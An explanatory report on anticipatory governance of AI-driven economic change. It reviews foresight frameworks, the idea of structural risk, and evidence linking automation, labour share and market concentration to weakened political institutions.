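# Anticipatory governance of AI-driven economic change: detecting structural risk before political or institutional breakdown

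## What is anticipatory governance, and what is a structural risk?

Anticipatory governance is the effort to build a capacity to foresee, debate and steer a technology's effects while they can still be managed. The idea developed in the 2000s in American research on nanotechnology and, separately, in proposals for reforming the White House, and it has since spread to artificial intelligence (AI). Structural risk is risk that arises from how a technology changes incentives, power and institutions, rather than from a single accident or misuse. Anticipatory governance of the structural risks of AI-driven economic change involves noticing that the change is making a society's political institutions more fragile, early enough to respond.

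Acting early is hard because nobody yet knows what harm a young technology will do, even though it is easy to change at that stage. By the time the harm is plain, firms, laws and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and scholars now call it the Collingridge dilemma. Town councils in 1905, for example, could easily have restricted cars but had few reasons to. Councils today know about smog and congestion, but they govern towns where many people cannot get to work without driving. Anticipatory governance tries to ease the dilemma, partly through better foresight and partly by keeping alternatives open so that later changes are easier.

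### A capacity developed around nanotechnology

In 2003 the US Congress passed a law on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) that called for research into its social effects and for regular public input. The National Science Foundation planned a single Center for Nanotechnology in Society at about $13 million, but funded two smaller ones instead. Arizona State University received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010.

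David Guston, a political scientist at the Arizona centre, described its work in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010). In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) he defined the aim as "a broad-based capacity extended through society" to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". The last phrase assumes, as Collingridge argued, that technologies become harder to control over time. Guston wants many groups to take part in governance, including laboratories and citizens. He is interested in the options between going ahead with a technology and banning it, such as licences, liability rules, standards, treaties, codes of conduct and even protest.

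Barben, Fisher, Guston and colleagues (2008) divided anticipatory governance into foresight, engagement and integration in their handbook chapter *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*.

At the Arizona centre, foresight meant producing several plausible futures for people to debate. Staff wrote short scenes based on the scientific literature, asked nanotechnology researchers to remove technical mistakes, and gave the scenes to classes and other groups to discuss. They also ran scenario workshops with laboratories. One was developing a table-top device to detect signs of disease in blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appeared, and its researchers changed the focus of their work after the workshop.

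Engagement brings in the general public, which can also lend legitimacy to whatever a government later does. In spring 2008 the centre held a National Citizens' Technology Forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement at six locations across the United States. Guston concluded that lay people can reach discerning judgements about emerging technology. He acknowledged reasonable concerns about the online part of the exercise and how much it demanded of participants.

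Integration means having social scientists work alongside engineers. One project trained ten doctoral students for this and coordinated twenty laboratory studies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia. Guston reports that the laboratory scientists became more reflective about their work and changed some of their practices. Barben and colleagues argued that the three capacities have to be used together. People in a public forum need possible futures to discuss, and social scientists in the laboratory need some idea of what the public values.

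This is the centre's own account, and the effects it records are on participants. Whether nanotechnology turned out differently for society is much harder to establish. Guston's 2014 article also discusses three criticisms: that nanotechnology is too indistinct to govern, that the public knows almost nothing about it, and that scholars who work so close to the laboratory become complicit in its hubris. The criticism about public ignorance applies less to AI, which many people have used, but the one about indistinctness applies more. AI's economic effects are mixed with those of interest rates, trade and ordinary automation, so anyone who wants to warn about them has to separate them out first.

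### Versions for governments

Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to US Vice President Al Gore, came to the same term from a different starting point. In *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2009), he complained that governments lurch from crisis to crisis. The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US intelligence community, published studies looking many years ahead, sometimes with the help of hundreds of scholars, but as far as Fuerth could tell, they had little impact on officials' thinking. He therefore focused on the link between foresight and decisions. His design has four parts: a system for producing foresight, a network that carries it into policy-making, feedback on how policies perform, and an open-minded institutional culture.

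Three years later, Fuerth and Faber (2012), in *Anticipatory Governance Practical Upgrades*, turned the design into changes that a US president could make without new legislation. They offer eighteen proposals for organising foresight, thirty-eight for getting agencies to work together, and steps for catching errors in a policy midway. One step is a continuous flow of "triggered indicators", which comes close to an early-warning system. *Anticipatory Governance*, from Fuerth's Forward Engagement project, likewise describes tracking events "just barely visible at the event-horizon". Former officials from administrations of both parties endorsed the general thrust of the report and judged it doable and affordable, but their endorsement is not evidence that the changes would have caught any particular crisis.

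Guston wants anticipatory governance to be a capacity spread through society and focused on emerging technologies, while Fuerth wants better systems inside one government for dealing with complex problems of any kind. Fuerth and Faber mention the term's use in nanotechnology only to say that they mean something else by it.

The most official version is the OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024). The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation, made up mostly of rich democracies, in which governments compare policies. Its framework has five elements:

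- guiding values, which should shape a technology from the setting of research agendas onwards;
- strategic intelligence, meaning usable knowledge about where a technology may go and what it may do;
- engagement with stakeholders and the wider society;
- agile regulation, including trials of new products under a regulator's supervision;
- international cooperation.

The part on strategic intelligence is the closest to a procedure. Officials scan for weak signals, judge how much concern a technology warrants and whether it is ripe for intervention, and then appraise it with a wider group of experts and citizens. Science ministers welcomed the framework in 2024, according to the OECD's *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies*, and the OECD has since built on it in a toolkit for neurotechnology.

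The OECD lists inequality and loss of trust in governing institutions among the harms that new technologies can contribute to. But its procedure is to start with a given technology and assess what that technology might do. This is not well suited to economic strain that builds up from thousands of separate uses of AI, by firms acting for their own reasons. To detect that strain, a government also has to monitor the condition of society.

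### Several futures, or the chance of one

Anticipation, in all these versions, means preparing for several futures, whereas early warning means estimating the chance of one named outcome within a stated time. A coastal town that plans for a high, a middling and a low rise in sea level is practising foresight. If a forecaster puts the chance of a flood on Thursday at, say, 30 per cent, that is an early warning. The town's plan for a high rise is not a mistake if the sea rises only a little, but the forecaster's estimates can be checked against what happens, at least over many forecasts.

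Guston excludes prediction from anticipatory governance. He denies that "anticipate" is a synonym for "predict", tracing it to Latin words for taking something into possession beforehand and connecting it with "capacity". His centre started a project on using plausibility, alongside probability or instead of it, to judge pictures of the future. Fuerth instead contrasts foresight with vision, by which he means a fixed image of the future held as a matter of faith. He writes, "Vision makes predictions. Foresight makes estimates." Foresight in this sense can include numerical estimates, provided that whoever produces them treats them as conditional and keeps revising them.

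Detecting structural risk before a breakdown requires both foresight and early warning. Foresight alone gives a government no reason to act this year rather than next, since every scenario remains plausible. Early warning alone is narrow, so a government that watches only its estimated chance of civil war may be unprepared for the slow capture of its courts. It makes sense for governments to use foresight to decide which outcomes to watch and which measures to have ready, and early warning to estimate how close each outcome is.

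The case for accepting the uncertainty of both is mostly about timing. A diagram in the McGuinness Institute's *Anticipatory Governance* (2026) compares two routes. On the first, officials pick up a weak signal, explore it, agree a strategy and keep reviewing it as evidence comes in. On the second, they rely on conventional scanning, and by the time they act the matter is in the headlines, risks have begun to multiply and policy is rushed. The diagram illustrates the argument without data, and the early route looks easy partly because its signal turns out to be real, whereas weak signals often turn out to be nothing.

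### Structural risk

The term "structural risk" comes from the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), they found that analysts sorted the dangers into misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain, the bad actor or the faulty machine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to include the earlier steps, where a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

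Their main example is the railways before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped bring about a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If the account is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

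Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer a test for structural risk. In cases of misuse or accident, better behaviour by one person, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, would usually have cut the risk substantially. A risk is structural to the extent that changing any one person's behaviour would barely change it. Labour displacement, which they list among their economic examples along with monopoly and the loss of privacy, fits this definition well. Suppose AI makes it cheaper to replace staff than to keep them. A firm that replaces its staff has done nothing malicious, and its software works. A firm that keeps its staff may lose business to rivals that don't, and total employment hardly changes either way. Appealing to individual managers' consciences will therefore achieve little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that such risks call for norms and institutions that shift many people's behaviour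 at once, and they admit how hard those are to create.

A technology's surroundings also affect the technology, and commercial pressure can contribute to what looks like a technical accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

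Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, builds these two directions of influence into a classification and adds a third category:

- **Antecedent structural causes** are conditions in society that make AI more dangerous. A company releases an unsafe model before testing it properly, because a competitor is close behind.
- **Antecedent AI system causes** are properties of AI systems that change society. Kilian's example is the algorithm that selects what people see on social media and may push them towards more extreme views.
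- **Deleterious feedback loops** are cycles in which each side worsens the other. Firms race for market share and states for security, public money feeds the private race, and deployment speeds up all round. Kilian counts American restrictions on advanced chips for China as part of such a loop, since they fed a black market and spurred China's own chip production.

The evidence under these headings varies. In discussing social media, Kilian relies heavily on what "is widely believed" about the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election, which is weak support for a causal claim. He also concedes that sorting the causes by type is a chicken-and-egg problem, because every cause in the scheme has an earlier cause of another type.

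A more basic objection is that the label may do little to distinguish one risk from another. Nearly every risk has structural causes if one looks far enough back, and some researchers whom Kilian cites hold that most AI risks are structural. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Sam Clarke allows that one could reserve the term for risks where structural causes are especially important, but warns that this category would have vague boundaries. Kilian himself suggests that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective than as a class of events. That seems right, but a perspective cannot be measured, so anyone who hopes to detect structural risk needs something narrower to look for.

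### Vulnerability, trigger and breakdown

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with an avalanche. They write that asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. A worn car tyre shows the same distinction. The worn tread is a *structural vulnerability*, a lasting condition that makes a crash more likely. The patch of wet road on which the car finally skids is the *trigger event*. Nobody can predict which patch it will be, or whether the car will skid at all, since plenty of people drive on bald tyres for a year without crashing. But any mechanic can measure the tread beforehand, and the law sets a minimum depth without anyone having to predict an accident. The change in the tread over time is the *risk trajectory*. It can improve as well as worsen, because people can replace tyres and governments can repair institutions.

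The comparison makes political risk look better understood than it is. Engineers know from many crashes and trials how tread depth relates to grip, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how, say, a fall in young people's employment relates to the survival of a constitution.

*Breakdown* also needs defining, because it covers four different things: civil war, an unconstitutional change of power such as a coup, the collapse of basic state functions such as policing or tax collection, and the loss of working democratic checks. A coup has a date, and the start of a civil war can be dated roughly, but the loss of democratic checks may have no date at all. A government can weaken its courts, press and electoral commission over ten years through minor, lawful steps, and observers will disagree about the year the checks stopped working. Kilian refers to this slower kind of damage when he distinguishes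 the erosion of trust, agency and social cohesion from a finite accident or attack.

When a collapse is sudden, as in a coup, forecasters can count the months between the warning and the event. To do the same for slow erosion, they must first choose the point at which it counts as breakdown, and reasonable people will choose different points. Vulnerability is also hard to distinguish from the outcome. Falling trust in elections might be a sign that a democracy could fail, or it might already be part of the failure. An analyst who counts it as both will find that it predicts failure very well, but only because they have measured the same thing twice.

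### From AI products to the AI economy

Most governance of AI consists of checking whether a given system is safe, accurate, fair and compliant with the rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), Francisco Herrera, a computer scientist at the University of Granada, proposes keeping those checks and also governing AI as a "regime", meaning the whole arrangement of money, data centres, technical ability, organisations and rules through which AI acts on an economy. He writes the regime's core as F → I → C → P. Finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure determines who can build capable systems, and capability makes productivity gains possible but doesn't guarantee them. Expectations of future productivity then bring in more finance, making the chain a loop.

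The danger in such a regime is what Herrera calls structural misalignment, where one part places demands on the others that they cannot absorb. For example, investors may keep expecting larger productivity gains than they get. Debts and share prices then depend on returns that are late or may never come, and firms may automate faster to justify what they have already spent. Every AI system could pass its safety inspection while this happens. Productivity gains could also arrive on schedule but go mainly to the owners of platforms and data centres, leaving other people worse off and less trusting.

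Herrera defines anticipatory governance as steering such developments before investments, routines and dependencies lock them in, which is Collingridge's concern applied to a whole economy. It requires public institutions to have four capacities. *Observability* is being able to detect things like market concentration, financial exposure and labour disruption. *Interpretability*, which in AI research usually refers to understanding the inner workings of a model, here means understanding how a change in one part of the regime affects the rest. *Controllability* is having instruments that can change the course of events, such as competition policy, public procurement, financial supervision and rules on access to computing power. *Adaptability* is being able to revise those instruments as conditions change. Controllability deserves the most attention because discussions of foresight tend to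 assume it. Foreseeing disruption two years ahead is of little use to a labour ministry that has no programme to expand and no power to start one.

Herrera calls his propositions "conceptual rather than empirically validated" and tests no hypothesis against data. He uses Spain and Chile to illustrate how countries can adopt AI widely without controlling the chips, capital and models behind it. He leaves the development of indicators to future research. He also names legitimacy and trust among the outcomes at stake, but does not trace step by step how an economic misalignment would weaken a court, a parliament or an election.

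## How could economic change driven by AI weaken political institutions?

Herrera leaves open how an economic disruption could weaken a court, parliament or election. It could do so in four ways. First, workers who lose their jobs or their standing may turn to radical parties. Second, if less of national income goes to wages, the state may run short of revenue just as more people need its help. Third, governments and employers that need workers less may have less reason to listen to them. Fourth, income and control may become concentrated in a few firms. Researchers have tested the first extensively, though mostly with data on industrial robots rather than AI. The other three depend much more on theory.

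### Lost work and radical votes

The first causal chain starts when machines take over part of people's jobs or make good jobs harder to get. Affected workers, or others who expect to be next, blame the parties that have governed and vote for one that promises protection. In Western Europe, this has often been a radical-right party, which is nationalist, opposed to immigration and critical of representative liberal democracy.

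Comparing the votes of regions with many robots and regions with few would not test this well. Firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may also be more content with mainstream parties, and strong unions may influence both robots and votes. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, tried to get round these problems in a study of 83 parliamentary elections in 14 West European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. They began with the industries each region had before the robots came:

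*Regional exposure = the sum, over all manufacturing industries, of (the industry's share of the region's jobs) × (new robots per worker in that industry nationwide)*

If car plants provided 20 per cent of a region's jobs and the country's car industry then installed 10 robots for every 1,000 of its workers, car making would add 2 robots per 1,000 workers to the region's exposure.

Next they replaced the national robot figures with figures for the same industries in other countries, which economists call using an instrumental variable. A local boom or a strong union in Turin cannot explain why car makers elsewhere in Europe bought robots, so the foreign figures should mostly reflect technical progress shared by all the countries. They also compared each region only with others in the same country at the same election.

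When exposure rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much regions typically differ), the radical right's share of the vote rose by 1.8 percentage points, nearly a third of its average share of 5.7 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 0.2 to 3.4 points, and the effect is only about half as large without the instrumental variable.

The same team also studied individuals, using responses from about 98,000 people in the European Social Survey. A person's current job can be a misleading measure of exposure to robots, because a car worker who lost his job to a robot and now cleans a restaurant appears to be in a safe occupation. The team therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the early 1990s, given their age, sex, education and region. They scored those jobs by how easily machines could do them and multiplied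 the result by the country's pace of robot adoption. A rise of one standard deviation in this measure increased the probability of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points. With a different score, based on workers' own views of how technology affects jobs, the increase was 1.3 points.

People with higher exposure were also less satisfied with the government and with how democracy worked, and less confident that they could influence politics. These attitudes are more directly relevant to the health of institutions than a vote for any particular party.

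A later version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), found that the link held after accounting for nativism, cultural traditionalism, globalisation and threats to status. Bocconi University, where the three work, reports a gap of 3.5 percentage points in radical-right voting between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure, compared with average support of around 5 per cent.

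The voters who respond this way are mostly not the poorest. In European Social Survey data from eleven West European countries, the likelihood of a radical-right vote rises by 3.9 points as the automation risk of a person's occupation rises from 0 to 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale. The increase appears among people who say they live comfortably or are "coping" on their income, and is slightly stronger among those who are coping, but there is no reliable increase among people who find it difficult to manage. Those in the worst difficulty turn away from the main left-wing parties as automation risk increases, and most of them seem not to vote. This is weaker evidence of causation than the robot studies because it compares people at one time and gives everyone in a broad occupational group the same risk score. But it is consistent with wider research on status. According to Equitable Growth's *Threats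 to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025), the core supporters of the far right are people who think they have something to lose, rather than people already at the bottom.

These voters do not move left, towards parties that offer to compensate them, even though other research finds that workers at risk of automation want the government to do more about inequality. Anelli and his co-authors suggest several reasons why the left has not benefited. Tight budgets have made promises of redistribution less credible, the mainstream parties have converged on economic policy, and unions, which used to connect factory workers to the left, have lost members as factories automated. Voters may also blame the wrong cause for their trouble. In one experiment that Anelli's team cites, people chose to lay off more immigrant workers when the layoffs were due to new machinery than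 when they were due to a general restructuring.

Another response is to withdraw from politics. *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) found that turnout in federal elections from 2000 to 2016 fell in counties more exposed to robots. Import competition hurt incomes about as much but did not reduce turnout. Someone who watched only the radical vote would miss this disengagement.

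This evidence does not make automation the main cause of radical politics. *Does automation increase support for the far right?*, a research review from the Washington think tank Brookings, attributes up to a third of the rise of extremism in Europe to economic uncertainty and gives automation a subsidiary role. A vote for a radical party is also not a breakdown in any of the four senses, since the party may lose, or may enter a coalition and obey the courts. Democratic checks break down only if the party wins power, tries to remove them and succeeds, and the voting studies do not cover any of those steps.

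### Robots and AI may affect different voters

Robots mostly replaced manual work in factories, whereas AI can also do much of the work of clerks, programmers and lawyers. These workers may not react as car workers did.

*The artificial intelligence shock and socio-political polarization* (Jacobs, 2024) linked the survey answers of 26,311 Americans to published estimates of how far technology might replace or assist people in their occupations. People in occupations that machines could more easily take over tended to be culturally conservative and economically left-leaning, while those in occupations that AI was more likely to assist tended to be socially liberal and fiscally conservative. Jacobs concludes that AI's division of the labour market may go along with political polarisation. The analysis adjusts for year and region, but it can't show that technology produced the difference, because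 people in different occupations, such as machinists and lawyers, disagreed about politics long before AI.

In Western Europe, however, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* finds, using observational and experimental data, that people in occupations more exposed to AI were more supportive of the mainstream right and less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right. AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does, not a forecast of job loss. The paper suggests that these workers expect the wage gains from AI to outweigh its harms to them. If so, their support for mainstream parties could depend on that expectation coming true. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* offers some support for this, finding that educated people who feel vulnerable to technology also change their party preferences. Whether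 people see their exposure to AI as a threat may matter more than the exposure itself.

Any backlash may also come from unfamiliar places. Brookings (2026) found that 62 of the 100 US counties with the highest AI exposure voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election. It attributes this pattern mainly to the kinds of work people do there. A worried accountant in a Democratic suburb might become more radical, or might just want a stronger safety net.

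The belief that AI destroys jobs can have political effects before those jobs disappear. Researchers in Vienna and Munich found that most people think AI destroys more work than it creates. According to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, they also showed that holding this belief more strongly causes people to be less satisfied with democracy and to take part less in debates about future technology. These effects appeared even though AI had so far had only a limited impact on employment.

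But dissatisfaction need not lead to radical mobilisation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tests how people respond to competing political stories about the economic effects of AI and automation. The stories changed people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less willing to take political action and less supportive of extreme petitions. So far, the direct evidence on AI points more to political disengagement than to radicalisation. However, few people have yet lost a job to AI, and those who do may react quite differently.

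### Wages and the tax base

The second chain runs through the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains with a simple model why AI might reduce it. In the industrial economy, output depends on technology *A*, capital *K* and labour *L*:

*Y = A F(K, L)*

Firms can build more machines and factories, but the supply of people grows slowly. Labour is therefore scarce, and Korinek credits this scarcity for the roughly twenty-fold rise in average returns to labour since pre-industrial times. He then assumes that AI and robots become able to do all human work. Machines, *M*, now add directly to labour:

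*Y = A F(K, L + M)*

In this model, a unit of machine work and a unit of human work are interchangeable, so they earn the same. People therefore receive *L / (L + M)* of total pay for work, where *L* is the amount of human work and *M* is the amount of machine work. For example, if machines did nine times as much work as people, people would receive a tenth of the total. The model leaves out work that customers insist on having a human do, and nobody knows when, if ever, its central assumption will hold.

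Milder versions of the effect have already occurred. Anelli and colleagues cite German research finding that robots raised the earnings of managers and highly skilled workers, lowered those of low- and medium-skilled workers, and reduced the labour share overall. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) cites evidence that earlier periods of technical progress reduced labour's share of income while capital's share grew.

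The effect on public finances depends on the tax system. If the state taxes wages at a rate *t<sub>L</sub>* and income from capital at *t<sub>K</sub>*, and *s* is the labour share, then its revenue as a share of national income is:

*t<sub>K</sub> + s (t<sub>L</sub> − t<sub>K</sub>)*

A lower labour share reduces tax revenue only if wages are taxed at a higher rate than capital income. Suppose national income is 100, wages make up 60 of it, and the tax rates are 30 per cent on wages and 15 per cent on capital income. Revenue is 24. If wages fall to 50 and national income stays the same, revenue falls to 22.5. But if AI also makes the economy about 7 per cent bigger, revenue returns to 24. A government could also raise the tax on capital, but that might drive some capital abroad.

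So the tax base need not shrink in absolute terms. The more likely difficulty is timing, because claims for unemployment benefit and retraining may come early, while extra growth or a reformed tax system takes years. Research on AI offers no direct evidence on whether a government with less money then loses authority. A link to the first chain is at least plausible, because voters who do not believe the state can afford to compensate them have less reason to support parties that promise compensation.

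### Governments that need workers less

Workers have influence outside elections because governments depend on them to pay much of the tax and staff offices and armies, and because they can strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this dependence helps keep states and economies serving human interests, and that it could fade as AI replaces people in one role after another. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone intending it, as each ministry or firm adopts a cheaper way of doing its work, which makes the danger structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. *AI's Economic Peril* (Bell and Korinek, 2023) makes a related argument about inequality. It holds that democracy and widely shared prosperity support each other, so a technology that damages one may damage both.

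Korinek's history suggests why scarcity might matter politically. He writes that before industry, land was the scarce resource and one more person was, in purely economic terms, dispensable. Industry made labour scarce and well paid. Voting rights also spread widely during the industrial age, as one would expect if governments listen to people they need. But literacy, cities, mass armies and the idea of equal citizenship spread in the same period, and their effects are hard to separate.

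Pensioners don't fit the theory easily. They can't strike and most no longer work, yet governments in many democracies are wary of cutting their pensions because they vote. Legal rights and habits of citizenship evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. A defender could reply that pensioners live among workers, who have influence and expect to grow old themselves. No one knows what would happen if most adults lacked that influence.

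States that live on oil revenue are perhaps the nearest comparison, since they can fund themselves without taxing many workers. Several are autocracies, but Norway, which had built strong institutions before it found oil, remained a democracy. If AI wealth has similar effects, a country's political future may depend more on the condition of its institutions beforehand than on the wealth itself.

One small part of this chain is already visible. Anelli and his co-authors point out that factory automation leaves unions with fewer workers they can easily organise. But many steps separate weaker unions from a state that ignores its citizens, and nobody has yet measured them.

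### Control in a few firms

The fourth chain concerns who owns and controls the technology. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) describes how this control could become concentrated in embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world. These machines depend on layers of suppliers for computing power, AI models, hardware, installation and sales. Even if thousands of businesses use the machines, a few chip or model suppliers may control what the machines can do, what they cost and how easily customers can switch. Liu cites OECD work showing that markets for AI infrastructure can be highly concentrated and hard for new firms to enter. The British competition authority has similarly warned about control over the large models that other products depend on.

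Liu is mainly worried about governance lag, where firms may deploy these machines faster than public institutions can notice the effects and respond. The layers of suppliers make the lag worse because they put control and consequences in different places. If a warehouse introduces mobile robots to carry goods while people continue to pick and pack, the local labour office may notice shorter hours or lower pay. But the firm whose software sets the pace of work may be in another country, outside the office's authority. Public bodies built to deal with one employer or industry find it hard to say who is responsible.

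Concentration could weaken democratic checks more directly if a government came to depend on a few firms for essential services, or if those firms used their wealth to shape the rules that apply to them. It could also obstruct the remedy for the second chain, a higher tax on capital, because the owners of capital have the most to lose from it. These fears are reasonable, but Liu's evidence is about markets rather than politics. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) expects AI production to remain concentrated, but also describes open-source communities as a durable counterweight and notes that computing costs keep falling.

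### Russia and Weimar Germany

Liu uses two historical cases to argue that economic change becomes dangerous when institutions adjust too slowly. In late Tsarist Russia, an already fragile state, rapid industrialisation coincided with weak political representation, repression and war. The result was a revolution that changed power unconstitutionally, followed by civil war. In Weimar Germany, unemployment rose from just under 1.3 million in the summer of 1929 to more than 6 million by early 1932. The government was short of money, society was deeply divided and the political order was vulnerable from the start. Germany's political system broke down as it lost its democratic checks.

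Liu warns that these cases "do not establish a simple causal path" from technology to political breakdown. Slow institutions were one factor among several, and Liu chose the cases because they were clear examples, not because such failures are typical. Estimating how often economic shocks destroy political systems would also require counting the countries whose systems survived similar shocks, such as the United States in the 1930s. In addition, the shock in Germany was a worldwide depression rather than a new technology.

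Even the connection between unemployment and extreme voting was inconsistent. Earlier work reviewed in *Climate of Hate*, a study of the German far right, found that unemployed people tended to vote for extreme parties, but these included the Communists as well as the Nazis. One analysis found a connection between unemployment and the far-right vote in the elections of 1932 and 1933 but not in 1930, when the Nazis made their breakthrough. The German case therefore suggests only that mass unemployment can help bring down a democracy that is already in trouble.

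### Why most transitions did not end in breakdown

The opposing case starts with earlier technologies that also frightened people at first. Makrehchi argues that societies eventually learned to govern the printing press, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet through new norms and institutions. Work changed but did not run out, because workers gained new tasks (reinstatement) as they lost old ones to machines (displacement). In the German research on robots, factories lost jobs, but other employers, mostly in business services, added enough to make up for them. However, an American study that Anelli's team cites found that each extra robot reduced local employment by about six workers, so the offset isn't automatic.

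Italo Colantone, who co-wrote the robot studies, is fairly optimistic on this point. He told Bocconi that import competition ruined whole industrial districts, but that the firms that adopt robots are usually successful and produce wealth that governments could use to compensate the losers.

"Eventually" can be a long time, though, and a clerk who loses her job at 50 gets little comfort from the jobs her grandchildren may have. The printing press helped bring about the Reformation, and Makrehchi notes that governing the technology took decades. He also argues that concentrated ownership, rather than the factories themselves, caused political tension in the industrial age, which gives some support to the fourth chain. Kurer and Palier (2019) point out that technological change produces politically relevant grievances whether optimists or pessimists are right about the long run.

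Welfare policies may do little to weaken the first chain, even though a worker with good unemployment benefit and a chance to retrain loses less. Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, combined 20 waves of an international survey and compared countries' spending, early retirement schemes and labour rules. Workers affected by technological change were more likely to vote for right-wing populists, and also for the mainstream left. Differences in compensation had little effect, and where they did matter, more generous spending and stricter regulation went with more populist voting among affected workers. This doesn't prove that welfare makes people radical, because governments may spend most where workers are already angriest.

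Part of the explanation may be that money replaces only some of what a job provides. In his 2026 survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, Jacobs classed 26 per cent of workers as valuing their job chiefly for pay and benefits. The others gave more weight to purpose, company or status. A fifth said they would stay in their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary. When workers expected AI to harm their industry, political pessimism rose most steeply among those who valued work for reasons other than money. The questions were hypothetical, and Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. But the answers suggest that a government could replace all lost wages and still face a good deal of anger.

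People who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly accept the same present facts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on a popular podcast. On jobs, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. One pair agreed that AI would eliminate jobs, but differed on whether the gains would concentrate and whether displacement would correct itself without government action. They also differed on values, including whether the transition was worth the loss of stability.

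### How well each link is supported

The evidence for these links varies widely, even within a single chain. "Measured" here means researchers have estimated the link from data, and "inferred" means the evidence comes from earlier technologies or events.

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Robots increase radical-right voting | Measured | Anelli and colleagues, 14 countries |
| Robots reduce turnout | Measured | Chugunova and colleagues, US counties |
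| Belief that AI destroys jobs lowers satisfaction with democracy | Measured | University of Vienna |
| Job losses from AI increase radical voting | Inferred from robots | Direct evidence on AI exposure is mixed |
| AI lowers the labour share | Inferred from robots and earlier technical change | Korinek supplies the theory |
| A lower labour share reduces tax revenue | Arithmetic, if wages bear higher tax and growth is weak | No measurement for AI |
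| Lower revenue weakens institutions | Conjecture | Weimar is an illustration |
| States that need workers less heed them less | Conjecture | Historical analogy |
| Concentrated control of AI weakens democratic checks | Conjecture | Liu describes market concentration, not its political effect |
| Radical voting leads to breakdown | Inferred from a few historical cases | Depends on the institutions already in place |

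## Why look for vulnerability before anything has visibly broken?

Much of the case that AI could weaken political institutions rests on inference or conjecture, so a government might reasonably prefer to wait until it sees real damage. The argument for looking earlier has four premises:

1. The signs that most people would accept as proof of damage appear late.
2. Governments need years to respond once they have that proof.
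3. Meanwhile, the damage can use up the tax revenue, trust and political support that a response requires, or harden into arrangements that are difficult to undo.
4. Measures cost less if they begin early.

If all this is true, a government that waits for visible damage may respond too late or pay far more than necessary, so it should look for structural vulnerability beforehand. But late signs of damage would do little harm if governments could respond at once, or if they responded slowly but always kept the means to respond.

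### Jobs that firms never create

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, describes three ways in which AI can reduce the labour share:

- Firms lay people off, which shows up in unemployment claims and official surveys of employers.
- Firms keep their staff but hold down pay, because AI gives them an alternative to those workers. This shows up in wage data.
- Firms stop creating new posts, which shows up in data on job advertisements, and only after a lag.

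Chen expects the hiring freeze to come first. It is also the hardest to detect at the time, because nobody files an unemployment claim when a job is never created. He calls this an "observation gap", in which displacement may be well under way before the standard labour statistics show any distress.

Suppose an insurance company has 1,000 claims clerks, a tenth of whom leave each year, and it stops replacing them. After three years it has 729 clerks and has dismissed nobody. The people it would have hired are still studying, working in a shop, or unemployed with no former employer to blame. The drop in staff is visible to anyone who examines the company, but a recession or a merger could cause the same drop.

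Chen asserts this order of events but does not test it directly. His closest evidence compares 22 broad groups of American occupations between 2019 and 2023. Wages grew more slowly in the groups more exposed to AI, while employment growth had no clear relation to exposure. Chen takes this as consistent with AI affecting pay and hiring before it causes layoffs. But wages in the exposed groups were already growing more slowly from 2015 to 2019, before generative AI, and the estimate of the extra slowdown afterwards was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. A widespread hiring freeze should also have slowed employment growth in those groups, as it does at the insurance company.

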